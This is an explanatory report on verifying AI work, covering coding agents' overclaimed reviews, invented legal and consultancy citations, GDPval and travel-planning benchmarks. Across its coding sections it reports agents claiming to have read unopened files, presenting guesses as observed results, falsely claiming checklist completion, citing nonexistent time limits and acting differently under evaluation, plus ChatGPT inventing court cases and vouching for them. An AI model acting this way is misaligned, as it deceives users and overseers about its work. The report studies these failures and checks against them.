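| Model | Opened every file | Incomplete reviews: admitted the gap | Left it unmentioned | Claimed a full review |
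| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Fable 5 was the model that most often opened every file. When it skipped some, it nearly always either claimed a full review or admitted skipping them. Grok rarely made a false claim but usually didn't mention what it had skipped. Across all runs, complete and incomplete, 54.6% ended in a misleading report.

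One objection is that a good reviewer doesn't need to open every file. An experienced auditor might search the code for risky commands and read only what turns up. Smyth and colleagues accept this as a legitimate way to work, and they counted an agent that disclosed it as having admitted the gap. The 67.9% is therefore not a failure rate in itself. The objection is stronger for the 27.5% that stayed silent, since a short planning brief may not need to list its sources. But the prompt had asked how the agent scoped its review, so these agents left part of the request unanswered. None of this excuses an agent that claims to have read a file it never opened.

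Using a model as judge introduces some uncertainty. A program decided which files an agent had opened, so the judge only had to interpret the agent's report, but reports can be ambiguous. "I reviewed the repository" could mean every file or only the important ones. The judge was also an Anthropic model, as were three of the twelve models it judged.

To find out whether the unread files mattered, the researchers had planted one to four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap did worst, missing 76.8%, partly because many of them were vetting the proofs, where the defects were hard to find. The comparison therefore doesn't show that making a false claim causes an agent to miss defects. The agents probably missed them because they hadn't read the relevant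 lines. They reported 83.2% of defects when all the relevant lines had appeared in their tools' output, and 1.8% otherwise. A false claim of a full review harms users by giving them no reason to look for what the agent missed.

Agents also don't always read all of a file they open. Among the runs that opened every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. These runs were not counted as overclaiming, however thorough their reports sounded.

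Splitting the work among subagents, which are further copies of a model that an agent can start to do part of its work, helped only partly. Smyth and colleagues ran another 1,200 reviews with six Claude and GPT models, and either required or forbade subagents. Requiring them led to more complete reviews and fewer false claims overall. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the agent failed to disclose this in its report in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The gaps in these reviews may have been smaller and easier to overlook. Another possible cause is that the main agent knows its subagents' work only from their reports. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the company's own report on the model's abilities and risks, in which Anthropic acknowledges that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

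The researchers adjusted the tasks while testing them on Claude Opus, and smaller or simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates they measured therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, and the behaviour is much less of a concern when an agent looks over three short files.

### Reports from real work

Yang and colleagues studied sessions that developers had agreed to share from public projects. In one, a developer reported that a program was failing because tables were missing from its database. The agent added calls to a routine for creating the tables, and reported that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The developer restarted the server and got the same errors. When the developer objected, the agent looked at the routine again and found that the routine threw away every block of database commands, because each block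 started with a comment for human readers.

The agent had changed the code as it said. But it had inferred that the tables would exist from having added the calls, and it reported this inference as if it had observed it. The developer, rather than the agent, did the simple check of restarting the server.

Yang and colleagues compared 435 randomly sampled reports with the records of the work that preceded them. They found at least one unfaithful claim, meaning a false or unsupported statement about the agent's actions or results, in 162 reports (37.24%). A hundred of these reports contained more than one. This standard is broader than overclaiming, since it includes wrong counts, guesses about a bug's cause that are presented as fact, and claims that go beyond the evidence but might be true. The researchers did not count claims as unfaithful if they could not settle them from the records,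 so they may have missed some.

The researchers sorted a separate set of 339 claims that the agent had admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. Of these, 69.3% overstated success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong copy of the project. Another reported that a fix was running and healthy, but the health check had come from the previous version. Both agents had done real work and could cite a real test result, which makes such reports easy to believe. The shares of different errors may not hold for reports in general, because users notice some kinds of error more easily than others.

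On average, users sent 4.3 more messages to fix these problems, and the agents spent 12.7 minutes responding and running commands. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, because a few cases took very long. These times leave out the pauses between an agent's reply and the user's next message, when the user may be reading, testing or thinking. They also cover only errors that somebody noticed, and unnoticed errors may do much more harm later.

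*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter test and found a lower rate. It had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared 61 of their final reports with the records. Nine reports (15%) claimed completions that the records contradicted, and all nine said the work was complete. No report that admitted partial failure was contradicted in this way. An admission of failure therefore seems more trustworthy than a claim of success, although the sample is small.

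Even an accurate report may mislead the customer. In 11 of the runs that built an agent from scratch, the new agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples its builder could see. These agents averaged 9.9 on new examples covering the rest of the customer's requirements. A builder that reported the first score would accurately describe its test results, but the customer would expect a working product.

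### Whether models seek to appear successful

In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, argues that such reports reflect a general tendency called apparent-success-seeking. The models act in ways that make their work look successful, sometimes at the expense of doing it well. Greenblatt says they stop early and claim to have finished, play down problems, and often cheat on very hard tasks without making this clear. Greenblatt argues that training has left them with a patchwork of habits that earned good scores, and doesn't think they are pursuing a hidden plan or sabotaging anything.

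The proposed cause is that, when a training task is hard to check, graders also reward work that only looks finished. Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a report that seems complete, 0.6 to one that admits a gap, and 0 to one it catches making a false claim. If the grader catches a share c of false claims, a report that falsely claims to be complete scores 1 − c on average. With these invented numbers, hiding the gap scores higher than admitting it when c is below 40%. When a program can check the task thoroughly, c is close to 1 and the incentive disappears. This would explain why Greenblatt sees the problem mostly on large tasks that are hard to check automatically.

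Smyth and colleagues suggest a second way training can go wrong, even if the grader makes no mistakes. If the training tasks are so easy that the model always does the work it reports, the reward never distinguishes between finishing a task and claiming to have finished it. The difference appears only when a user later assigns something long and tedious.

Greenblatt's evidence comes mainly from personal use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, Opus 4.5 had to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks. It wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they ran had not changed. Opus 4.5 described this in its report as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. In another case, a model ran a script to set up some computers and reported that the job was done, even though the script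 had printed errors.

Greenblatt also tried to stop models from finishing early by making them go through a checklist. The software let them exit only after they said they had completed it, and they sometimes said so when they had not. They also cited time limits that did not exist.

This is one person's experience, and Greenblatt says it is not typical, since the tasks were unusually hard and often ran without supervision. It is still useful evidence, because Greenblatt knew the tasks well enough to notice what was missing, and many users would not have. The examples can show that the behaviour occurs, but not how often or whether grading causes it.

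The main alternative explanation is that the models aren't yet able to do better. An agent may lose track of what it has done in a long session, or fail to realise that its evidence is too weak. Greenblatt concedes that it is often unclear how much a lack of ability explains a particular failure. It seems a good explanation in the database case, since the agent apparently hadn't noticed that its routine threw the commands away.

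Lack of ability is a less convincing explanation when an agent claims to have read files it never opened, because the list of files it opened is in its context. Greenblatt reports that if you ask a model that left something out whether it completed all the instructions, it typically says right away that it didn't. So the model can find the omission but doesn't look for it, or doesn't mention it, unless asked. Smyth and colleagues also found no sign that the more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were less likely to mislead readers about an incomplete review. This is evidence against a simple lack of ability, although all of these models could share the same weakness.

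Ordinary progress should solve the problem if ability is the only cause, but if grading is the cause, developers also have to change what they reward. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI tried this by training its o3 model on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. On OverclaimBench, 93.6% of the incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading. Nobody has tested the same models without the training, so it may have helped, but it didn't carry over to long reviews.

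Greenblatt expects improvement, with about a 70% chance that these particular problems will be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they will almost disappear. These estimates are for tasks as hard for future models as Greenblatt's were for Opus. Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts themselves disagree about what counts as good work.

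### What developers measure

Anthropic has measured a large improvement in how honestly models summarise one kind of coding session, in which tests fail and some features are missing. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8.

But Fable 5 also claimed a full review in 74% of its incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench. In Anthropic's test, the session contains failing tests that plainly show something is wrong, but a file the agent never opened produces no error message. To notice the omission, the agent has to compare what it did with what the user asked for. Fable 5 may therefore be good at reporting visible failures and still poor at noticing or reporting omissions. A developer who measures only how it reports visible failures would conclude that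 the problem is nearly solved.

Anthropic also documented repeated failures in 886 sessions of real use by its own staff, according to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos 5. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* attributes these failures to a lack of diligence and honesty, not of capability. The model could certainly have run the checks, but it may have lacked the ability to judge when a check is worthwhile.

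Anthropic reports that its monitoring of the later Mythos 5.1 found no overtly malicious actions and no long-term strategic deception. But under pressure the model is less honest than other recent Claude models, and it more often follows instructions to lie. The monitoring result is weak evidence about whether the model overstates its work, because an agent can do that without a long-term strategy.

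OpenAI looked for misconduct by GPT-5.6 in its own employees' coding tasks and found that the model went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. The longest bar in the company's chart represents about 0.25% of tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. This figure can't be compared directly with the 93.6% on OverclaimBench, which covers only long reviews that an agent had left incomplete. OpenAI's figure covers ordinary work, most of which gives a model little occasion to misbehave. The figures also depend on how closely someone checks. Yang and colleagues checked each claim in a report against the records, and a monitor that searches for serious misconduct would not flag most of what they found.

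Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 32% for Opus 5 (cheema, 2026). In the post that reports these figures, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

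Most of the evidence on overclaiming is about older models. Greenblatt used Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and OverclaimBench tested Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The real sessions come from a collection that researchers first described in April 2026, so many probably involve models released before then. Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

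*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), an early outside test based on a couple of days' work, reported that Fable 5.2 cheated in only about 10% of runs on a set of tasks designed to tempt it, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. In one task where it did cheat, adding a line that said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the rate from 34% to 7%. In some runs, the model described its solution with numbers that differed only slightly from those in its code, but enough to hide what the code did. The post tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 overclaims about as much as Opus 5.5. If that is right, Greenblatt's forecast, which runs until April 2027, has not yet come true on this point.

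### Comparing a report with the record

Users can ask an agent whether it did everything they asked. This takes seconds and, in Greenblatt's experience, usually gets an accurate answer, though the program conversion was complete only after several such questions. Asking works less well for errors like the one in the database case, where the agent had not detected the fault in its routine.

A more thorough method is to have a second model compare the report with the transcript. Yang and colleagues built such a detector, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It picks out each checkable claim in the report, looks for matching evidence in the transcript, and returns a verdict with the relevant excerpts and a reason. It also uses a list of typical faults to guide its checks. For example, it checks which conditions the agent tested before claiming success, and whether a reported test result belongs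 to the right version of the program.

One report described a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the code had a button for loading more. FaithDetector detected the mismatch. The same model missed it when the researchers gave it the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

The researchers compared the two methods on 2,356 claims. Their published rates imply that 484 of the claims were unfaithful and that the results were as follows:

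| Method | Unfaithful claims caught | Unfaithful claims missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 |
| Same model, simple question | 289 | 195 | 78 |

Some of the false alarms occurred because FaithDetector was too strict. In one, an agent said that installing some software had created a certain file. Installation normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not checked afterwards that the file existed.

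These numbers measure the detector's agreement with the researchers' own labels, which may contain some of the same mistakes. The detector also needs evidence in the record. If an agent never tested a feature, the detector can flag a claim about it as unsupported, but someone still has to run the feature to find out whether it works.

Developers could also use such a detector to train agents, but Yang and colleagues warn that the agents might learn to evade it. If training rewards only the absence of false claims, an agent can also do well by reporting almost nothing. The researchers therefore suggest scoring an agent's report separately from its work, and marking down reports that are too vague as well as those that claim too much. For example, an agent that tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program should report that this test passed and that nobody has yet tried the plugin in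 the program itself.

Greenblatt found that reviewing models, combined with instructions written for the specific problem, solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of another. The reviewers sometimes accepted the agent's own write-up, even when Greenblatt had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating it contained. They did better when he told them what kind of cheating to look for, but a user can only do this if they already suspect what might be wrong.

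## Court filings and consultancy reports with invented sources

A coding agent leaves a transcript that someone can compare with its report. Legal briefs and consultancy reports rarely come with such a record, but readers can check whether the cited judgments and books exist. In two well-known incidents, lawyers and consultants still submitted documents with invented sources.

### Mata v. Avianca

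Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca because a serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked the court to dismiss the case because Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on airlines' liability. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. Schwartz usually worked in New York state courts, and his firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases. He had heard of ChatGPT from relatives and the press, and he thought it was a "super search engine".

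Judge Castel's ruling in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) describes the prompts Schwartz then gave ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to "argue that the statute of limitations is tolled by bankruptcy of defendant" ("tolled" means paused). The answer supported his argument but cited no cases, so he asked for supporting case law, then for specific holdings, and then for more cases. ChatGPT made up the cases. Schwartz wrote his prompts as if helpful cases existed, and the ruling includes no prompt in which he asked whether the argument was right.

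The firm filed its brief on 1 March. Schwartz was not admitted to that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca had read it for style and grammar but had not looked at any of the cases it cited.

Schwartz looked for one of the decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, and couldn't find it. He told the court he had thought the case might be unpublished or hard to access, and that it never occurred to him that ChatGPT could have invented it. It is unclear whether he searched before the March filing or only before a second submission in April, but he mentioned the failed search in neither.

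On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. The court couldn't find them either and ordered LoDuca to file copies. Schwartz compiled the excerpts that ChatGPT had written, and LoDuca signed this filing too. Reading the excerpts would have raised suspicion. *Varghese* begins as a claim over a man's death and turns into a complaint by a passenger whom the airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". Another decision cites itself as precedent.

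Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. It replied that the case was real and that he could find it in the main legal databases. His first affidavit gave the impression that he had asked before submitting the cases. He later declared that he had asked only in May, after the court had threatened sanctions and when he already suspected the answer. Castel counted these shifting explanations against him. The reply would have been useless as a check whenever he asked, because the same chatbot had produced the case.

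In June 2023, Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, because LoDuca had checked nothing and Schwartz had ignored strong signs that the cases did not exist. Sloppy research alone would not have been enough for that finding. Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to send the ruling to their client and to each judge ChatGPT had named as the author of an invented opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, and wrote that things would look quite different if the lawyers had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

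### The Deloitte report

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, its system for penalising jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed errors in the final report, dated 4 July 2025, and alerted the media, according to Fortune (2025).

Letters and emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) include a journalist's questions about Deloitte's sources. Deloitte had cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that do not exist, although she has written a real one with a similar title. A 2012 journal article by Carolyn Adams did not appear to exist either. Another reference had a real author, Terry Carney, and the right journal, year and volume, but the wrong title. Five days after these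 first questions, the journalist asked about a quotation from a federal judge, whose name Deloitte had misspelt. The quotation was attributed to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that has no such paragraphs.

Deloitte explained the errors in a letter released by the Department of Finance (2025). At the end of the project, its staff had used AI tools to shorten a summary of that court case, and to complete and format the citations using a list of sources. This looks like clerical work, which may be why nobody treated it as risky. But a model asked to complete a reference can invent a plausible title or page number to fill a gap. According to the letter, staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology six weeks later, the chief executive conceded that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). It is unclear from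 the two statements how much checking the staff did.

The client had also checked links in the report. A second set of emails from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) shows that three days before the report's date, an official sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, including nine entries about broken links. But the references to the invented books and the invented article had no links, so this check could not expose them.

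After the journalist's questions, the department looked up the references one by one. Its notes list sources that nobody could find, wrong dates, misspelt names and a report attributed to the wrong Senate committee. Three footnotes give the same wrong number for an ombudsman's report, but the department flagged only two of them and marked the third as accurate.

The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587 and complained that the firm had not told it AI had caused the errors. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund on the report, which had cost about US$290,000, according to Fortune.

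Deloitte corrected the references and stood by all its findings and recommendations. It suggested replacing the missing article by Adams, supposedly about social security, with one she had written about the office of Australia's information commissioner. If a firm can replace sources like this without changing any findings, the findings were probably never based on the original sources.

### What a count of court cases can show

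Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained 206 cases in July 2025 (NPR, 2025). By October 2026 it contained 2,184, of which 1,492 were from the United States (Vaquill, 2026). Charlotin added an average of more than four cases a day between those dates.

UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision, when it points out that even specialised legal research tools make things up, although they retrieve real documents before they answer. It also cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% for such tools, though current tools may do better. A lawyer who has learned from *Mata* not to rely on a general chatbot therefore still has to look up the cases a specialised tool cites.

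Judges now expect lawyers to know the risks of using AI. One wrote that "ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course on using AI in legal practice, but still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they are right on the merits.

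Charlotin, in *AI Hallucination Cases*, explains what the database covers. It mainly includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions, and does not try to cover every false citation or every use of AI in court. The number of new cases in a year is therefore roughly

N × e × c

where N is the number of filings written with AI, e is the share of them that contain invented material, and c is the share of those that someone catches, a court writes about and Charlotin finds. Suppose that new cases increase tenfold from one year to the next. If five times as many filings involve AI and the chance of getting into the database has quadrupled, then the error rate e has halved.

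The database shows that invented citations still reach courts, years after the news coverage of *Mata*. It can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain them, or whether models or lawyers are getting better or worse. Because it records only decisions about invented citations, it also omits those that no one noticed.

### Why people don't check what they could

Looking up references takes little time compared with writing a report. Deloitte's had about 140 footnotes, so at three minutes each (an assumed figure) the job would take seven hours. A random sample takes even less. If one reference in ten is invented, a sample of 20 will contain at least one invented reference with a probability of

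1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

and that takes an hour. In *Mata*, the court asked for copies of nine decisions, and the lawyers later admitted that ChatGPT had made up six of them. Looking up just one at random would have had a two in three chance of hitting an invented case.

In Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech, who studies how people work with automated systems, explains why people often don't check AI output. She uses the term "verification burden" for the time and mental effort that checking takes. A person checking the output doesn't know whether there is an error, where it might be or what it would look like. The text gives few clues, because a model produces good and bad work in the same confident style, and people tend to believe text that is easy to read. Schwartz described the invented cases as having "detailed fact patterns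 and legal analysis that sounded authentic".

It is also hard to know when to stop checking. A writer can usually tell when a report is finished, but someone who has checked 60 references and found nothing wrong can't be sure about the next 80. A checker who finds an error has to correct it and check again, and one who finds none has nothing to show for the effort. Feigh compares this to airport security, where screeners miss rare threats more often than common ones. People may therefore become worse at noticing models' mistakes as those mistakes become rarer.

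Feigh's account fits Deloitte's missed footnotes better than it fits Schwartz, who chose the right thing to check. He looked up *Varghese*, could not find it, and dismissed the result because he was sure that ChatGPT could not invent a case. He needed to know that models make up sources, and easier lookups would not have helped him. Few people knew this in early 2023, but most lawyers should know it now.

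Any calculation of the time saved by delegating is too favourable if it leaves out the losses that missed errors cause other people. In *Mata*, Avianca's lawyers and the court spent time searching for cases that didn't exist. Judge Linda Kevins of New York's Supreme Court complained of the same problem in a January 2026 ruling, according to AFP. In the Deloitte case, academics, a journalist and the client's staff did much of the checking that the client had paid for.

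The same thing happens inside companies on a smaller scale. Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, use the term workslop for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. The researchers, from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University, surveyed 1,150 full-time US employees. About 40% said they had received workslop in the past month, and they estimated that it made up around 15% of the work they received. They spent nearly two hours on average dealing with each case. From these answers and the respondents' salaries, the researchers estimated the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee.

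These figures are rough because respondents had to guess whether a colleague had used AI, and people remember annoying documents better than useful ones. The survey also asked only about the time recipients lost. If a sender saves four hours and the recipient loses two, the company still gains. Some of the recipients' time would have been lost anyway, since colleagues sent each other bad memos before ChatGPT.

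### Errors that a lookup doesn't reveal

Suppose a consultant's report recommends that a town close its swimming pool because visits have fallen by a third. The reference is real and the figure is correct, but the report doesn't mention that the pool was shut for repairs for four months that year. Checking every footnote won't reveal this error of judgement. To find it, a reader has to know what the report should have considered, as the pool's manager immediately would.

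In *Mata*, Castel found that almost none of the real decisions in the brief supported the points the lawyers cited them for. A quick search would confirm that these cases exist, but not whether they fit the argument. The employment department's notes on Deloitte's references mostly concern whether each source exists and its details are correct, so they don't establish whether the sources support the report's claims, let alone whether its recommendations are sound.

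OpenAI's GDPval comparisons of professional work measure quality in this broader sense. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each of 220 tasks three times, and three experts graded each attempt. The experts ranked the deliverables and explained their choices. The deliverables were unlabelled, but their style may sometimes have revealed who produced them. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

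The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The researchers had other experts rate how bad the model's work was in a sample of GPT-5's losses. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", for failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought the model's work was better than the human's, a kind of disagreement that doesn't arise from looking up a citation.

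GDPval scores have since risen. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of tasks in December 2025, against 38.8% for GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2* called the model the company's first to perform at or above expert level on the test. GPT-5.5 set a new record in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The results table in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model released in September, no longer includes GDPval.

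Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, and ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. Claude Opus 5.5 leads the latest leaderboard with 1866. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the company set the scale in June 2026 so that human experts' work would score about 1000. Artificial Analysis (2026) adjusted the scale again in September, so 1000 may no longer be the human level. If it still is, a rating of 1866 would mean beating the experts more than 99% of the time. In the first version of GDPval-AA, another model judged the work instead of an expert.

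### Whether checking still leaves a gain

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time an expert would save by having a model attempt a task first. A task took an expert 404 minutes on average, and reviewing a model's attempt took 109. If the expert reviews one attempt and does the whole task by hand whenever the attempt isn't good enough, the expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)·H

where M is the time the model takes, R the review time, w the model's win rate against the human professional, and H the time to do the task by hand. For GPT-5, this comes to about 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes, which gives the 1.12-fold speedup at the bottom of the study's range. If the expert keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time is (M + R)/w ≈ 291 minutes, which gives the 1.39 at the top.

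These are calculations from averages, and nobody timed experts working this way. Some of the assumptions make the model look worse than it is. The calculation assumes that the expert discards every attempt that loses to the human version, though many of these were usable. If the expert redid only the bad or catastrophic attempts, the same figures would give about 185 minutes, or 2.2 times as fast. The estimate also leaves out the time somebody would spend reviewing a human's work. A better model also increases the speedup. With GPT-5.2's score and the same review time, it is about 1.75 times even if the expert discards every losing attempt.

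Other assumptions also favor the model. The formula assumes the review is always right, although the experts often disagreed with each other. The graders could compare the attempt with a professional's finished work, which someone who delegates a task doesn't have. The prompts also spelled out what was needed. When the researchers shortened them by more than half on average, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context. The estimate also ignores the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which the researchers acknowledge can be very high in some fields.

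Feigh cites economists who found productivity gains in office work, but also the study of consultants who were right less often with a model than without one. Feigh proposes measuring the cost of the whole process, up to the point where someone can trust the result, but does not claim that checking always cancels the gain.

There is a strong case for a net gain with citations. Seven hours of lookups is a small part of a review that took Deloitte half a year, and an hour's sample would probably have shown that the full check was necessary. The harm from errors of judgement is harder to estimate. GPT-5's figures suggest that a little under 2% of its attempts were catastrophic. If the expert missed all of these, each would need to create only about 40 hours of extra work to cancel out the 44 minutes saved per task.

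## Travel plans and medical advice

People who ask a model for an itinerary, or for advice about a stomach pain, often learn that the answer was bad only after paying for the hotel or waiting too long to see a doctor. Such requests are common, since practical guidance is the largest category of ChatGPT use. A good answer also depends on personal facts that people may not think to mention, such as a bad knee.

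### What a program can check in an itinerary

Suppose Marta asks a model to plan a long weekend in a city she has never visited. She is going with her father and wants to spend at most €600, not counting the journey. The model suggests:

| Day | Plan |
| --- | --- |
| Saturday | Arrive at 11:40, lunch, cathedral from 14:00 to 15:30 |
| Sunday | Castle from 10:00 to 12:30, boat trip at 13:00, concert at 20:00 |
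| Monday | Art museum from 10:00 to 12:00, train home at 14:15 |

The rooms cost €260, meals €210, tickets €90 and buses €30. A program with the right data can add these costs and confirm that the total of €590 is within the budget. It can reject Sunday's plan because the bus from the castle to the pier takes 45 minutes and the plan allows only 30. It can also reject Monday's plan because the museum is closed on Mondays.

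The program can't check whether Sunday will exhaust Marta's father, or whether he likes art. It could check some of this if Marta said more. If she wrote that he can't climb more than 50 steps, and the database gave the number of steps at each sight, the program could reject the castle too. But she may not mention his knees because she doesn't know that the castle has 200 steps. The plan determines which facts about the traveller matter, and she writes the request before she sees the plan.

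### Test scores for travel planning

*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from requirements that a program can check. It has 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. An agent searches a closed database of about four million entries, mostly flights, and writes a plan. A script checks the plan against eight common-sense rules, such as not visiting the same restaurant twice, and against the traveller's requirements, such as a budget or a room that allows pets. A plan passes only if it satisfies every rule and requirement that applies.

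GPT-4-Turbo, the best model in the original test, passed 0.6% of the time. It passed 4.4% of the time when the researchers put the necessary information in the prompt, so that it only had to plan. In this easier version it satisfied 80.6% of the individual common-sense rules. If it satisfied each of the eight rules independently at that rate, it would satisfy all of them in

0.806^8 ≈ 18%

of plans, and the actual figure was 15.2%. The travellers' own requirements reduced this to 4.4%. Small errors therefore accumulate quickly in a long plan, though not all of them matter equally. A traveller may not mind eating at the same restaurant twice, but will mind if the plan gives the same flight number for the outward and return journeys, as one of GPT-4-Turbo's did.

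Newer systems have surpassed those scores. *TriFlow* (2025) reports a pass rate of 91.1%, and *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) reports 91.7%, or 94.4% with the information supplied. Both used the benchmark's 180 validation requests. Most of the gain seems to come from software that divides up the task and has the model revise its plans, rather than from better models. *TriFlow* used GPT-4o, which passed only 8.3% when Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues simply asked it for a plan in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024). Developers can design such software around the rules they know the script will check, so these scores don't show that a chatbot would plan Marta's weekend equally well.

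Models did worse on *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026), a harder test that gave 15 models 533 solvable trips and 267 impossible ones, all based on an invented but consistent database. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did best, getting 46.2% of the solvable trips completely right, while the median model got 6.6%. GPT-5.6 was good at much of what a program can easily check. Its visits and journeys fitted the opening hours and travel times in 86.3% of plans, and it correctly explained why a trip was impossible 97.0% of the time.

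GPT-5.6 most often failed to meet needs that the request did not state. Many requests specified a type of traveller, such as elderly people or a family with children, and the researchers drew up a list of facilities for each type. To pass, a plan had to include bookings with suitable facilities in every city. GPT-5.6 failed this requirement on 53.7% of the trips where it applied. Its next most common failure, impossible travel times, affected 13.3%.

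Lists like these let a program score how well a plan meets unstated needs, but they assume that everyone of a given type needs the same things. Marta's father, for example, might be a retired mountain guide whose needs differ from those on the list. The score may also understate what current systems can do, because Qi and colleagues limited each agent to 15 tool calls and could not test Claude models from their location, and OpenAI has since released stronger models. A perfect score would not guarantee an ideal trip. The reference plans all score 100%, but 15 people gave them an average rating of 4.25 out of 5 for realism and whether a traveler could follow them.

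Some models seem to be much better at judging whether a trip is possible than at planning it. In *LiveGeo* (2026), a benchmark of geographical tasks, two Gemini models scored 97.1% on judging feasibility but about 19–21% on most measures of the route.

Models also still invent places and connections. About 5% of GPT-5.6's answers in TREK, and 18% of the median model's, named something that didn't match the database, such as a hotel that wasn't listed or a flight with the wrong times. A traveller who doesn't look up every booking may discover the error only on arrival. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 news story about a wave of travel guidebooks, mostly produced with language models, that disappointed buyers who had expected plans they could use.

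### A model proposes and a program checks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, and his colleagues argue that people easily mistake general knowledge about planning for a plan that works. A model can list what a wedding usually involves without accounting for two events that can't happen at the same time. They recommend using the model to generate plans and separate programs to check them.

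In Marta's case, the model would submit its itinerary to several checkers. One would report that Sunday's bus arrives too late for the boat, and another that the museum doesn't open on Monday. A separate program would combine these problems into a new prompt, and the model would revise the itinerary. The process would repeat until the plan passes every check or the system reaches a limit, which Gundawar and colleagues set at ten rounds.

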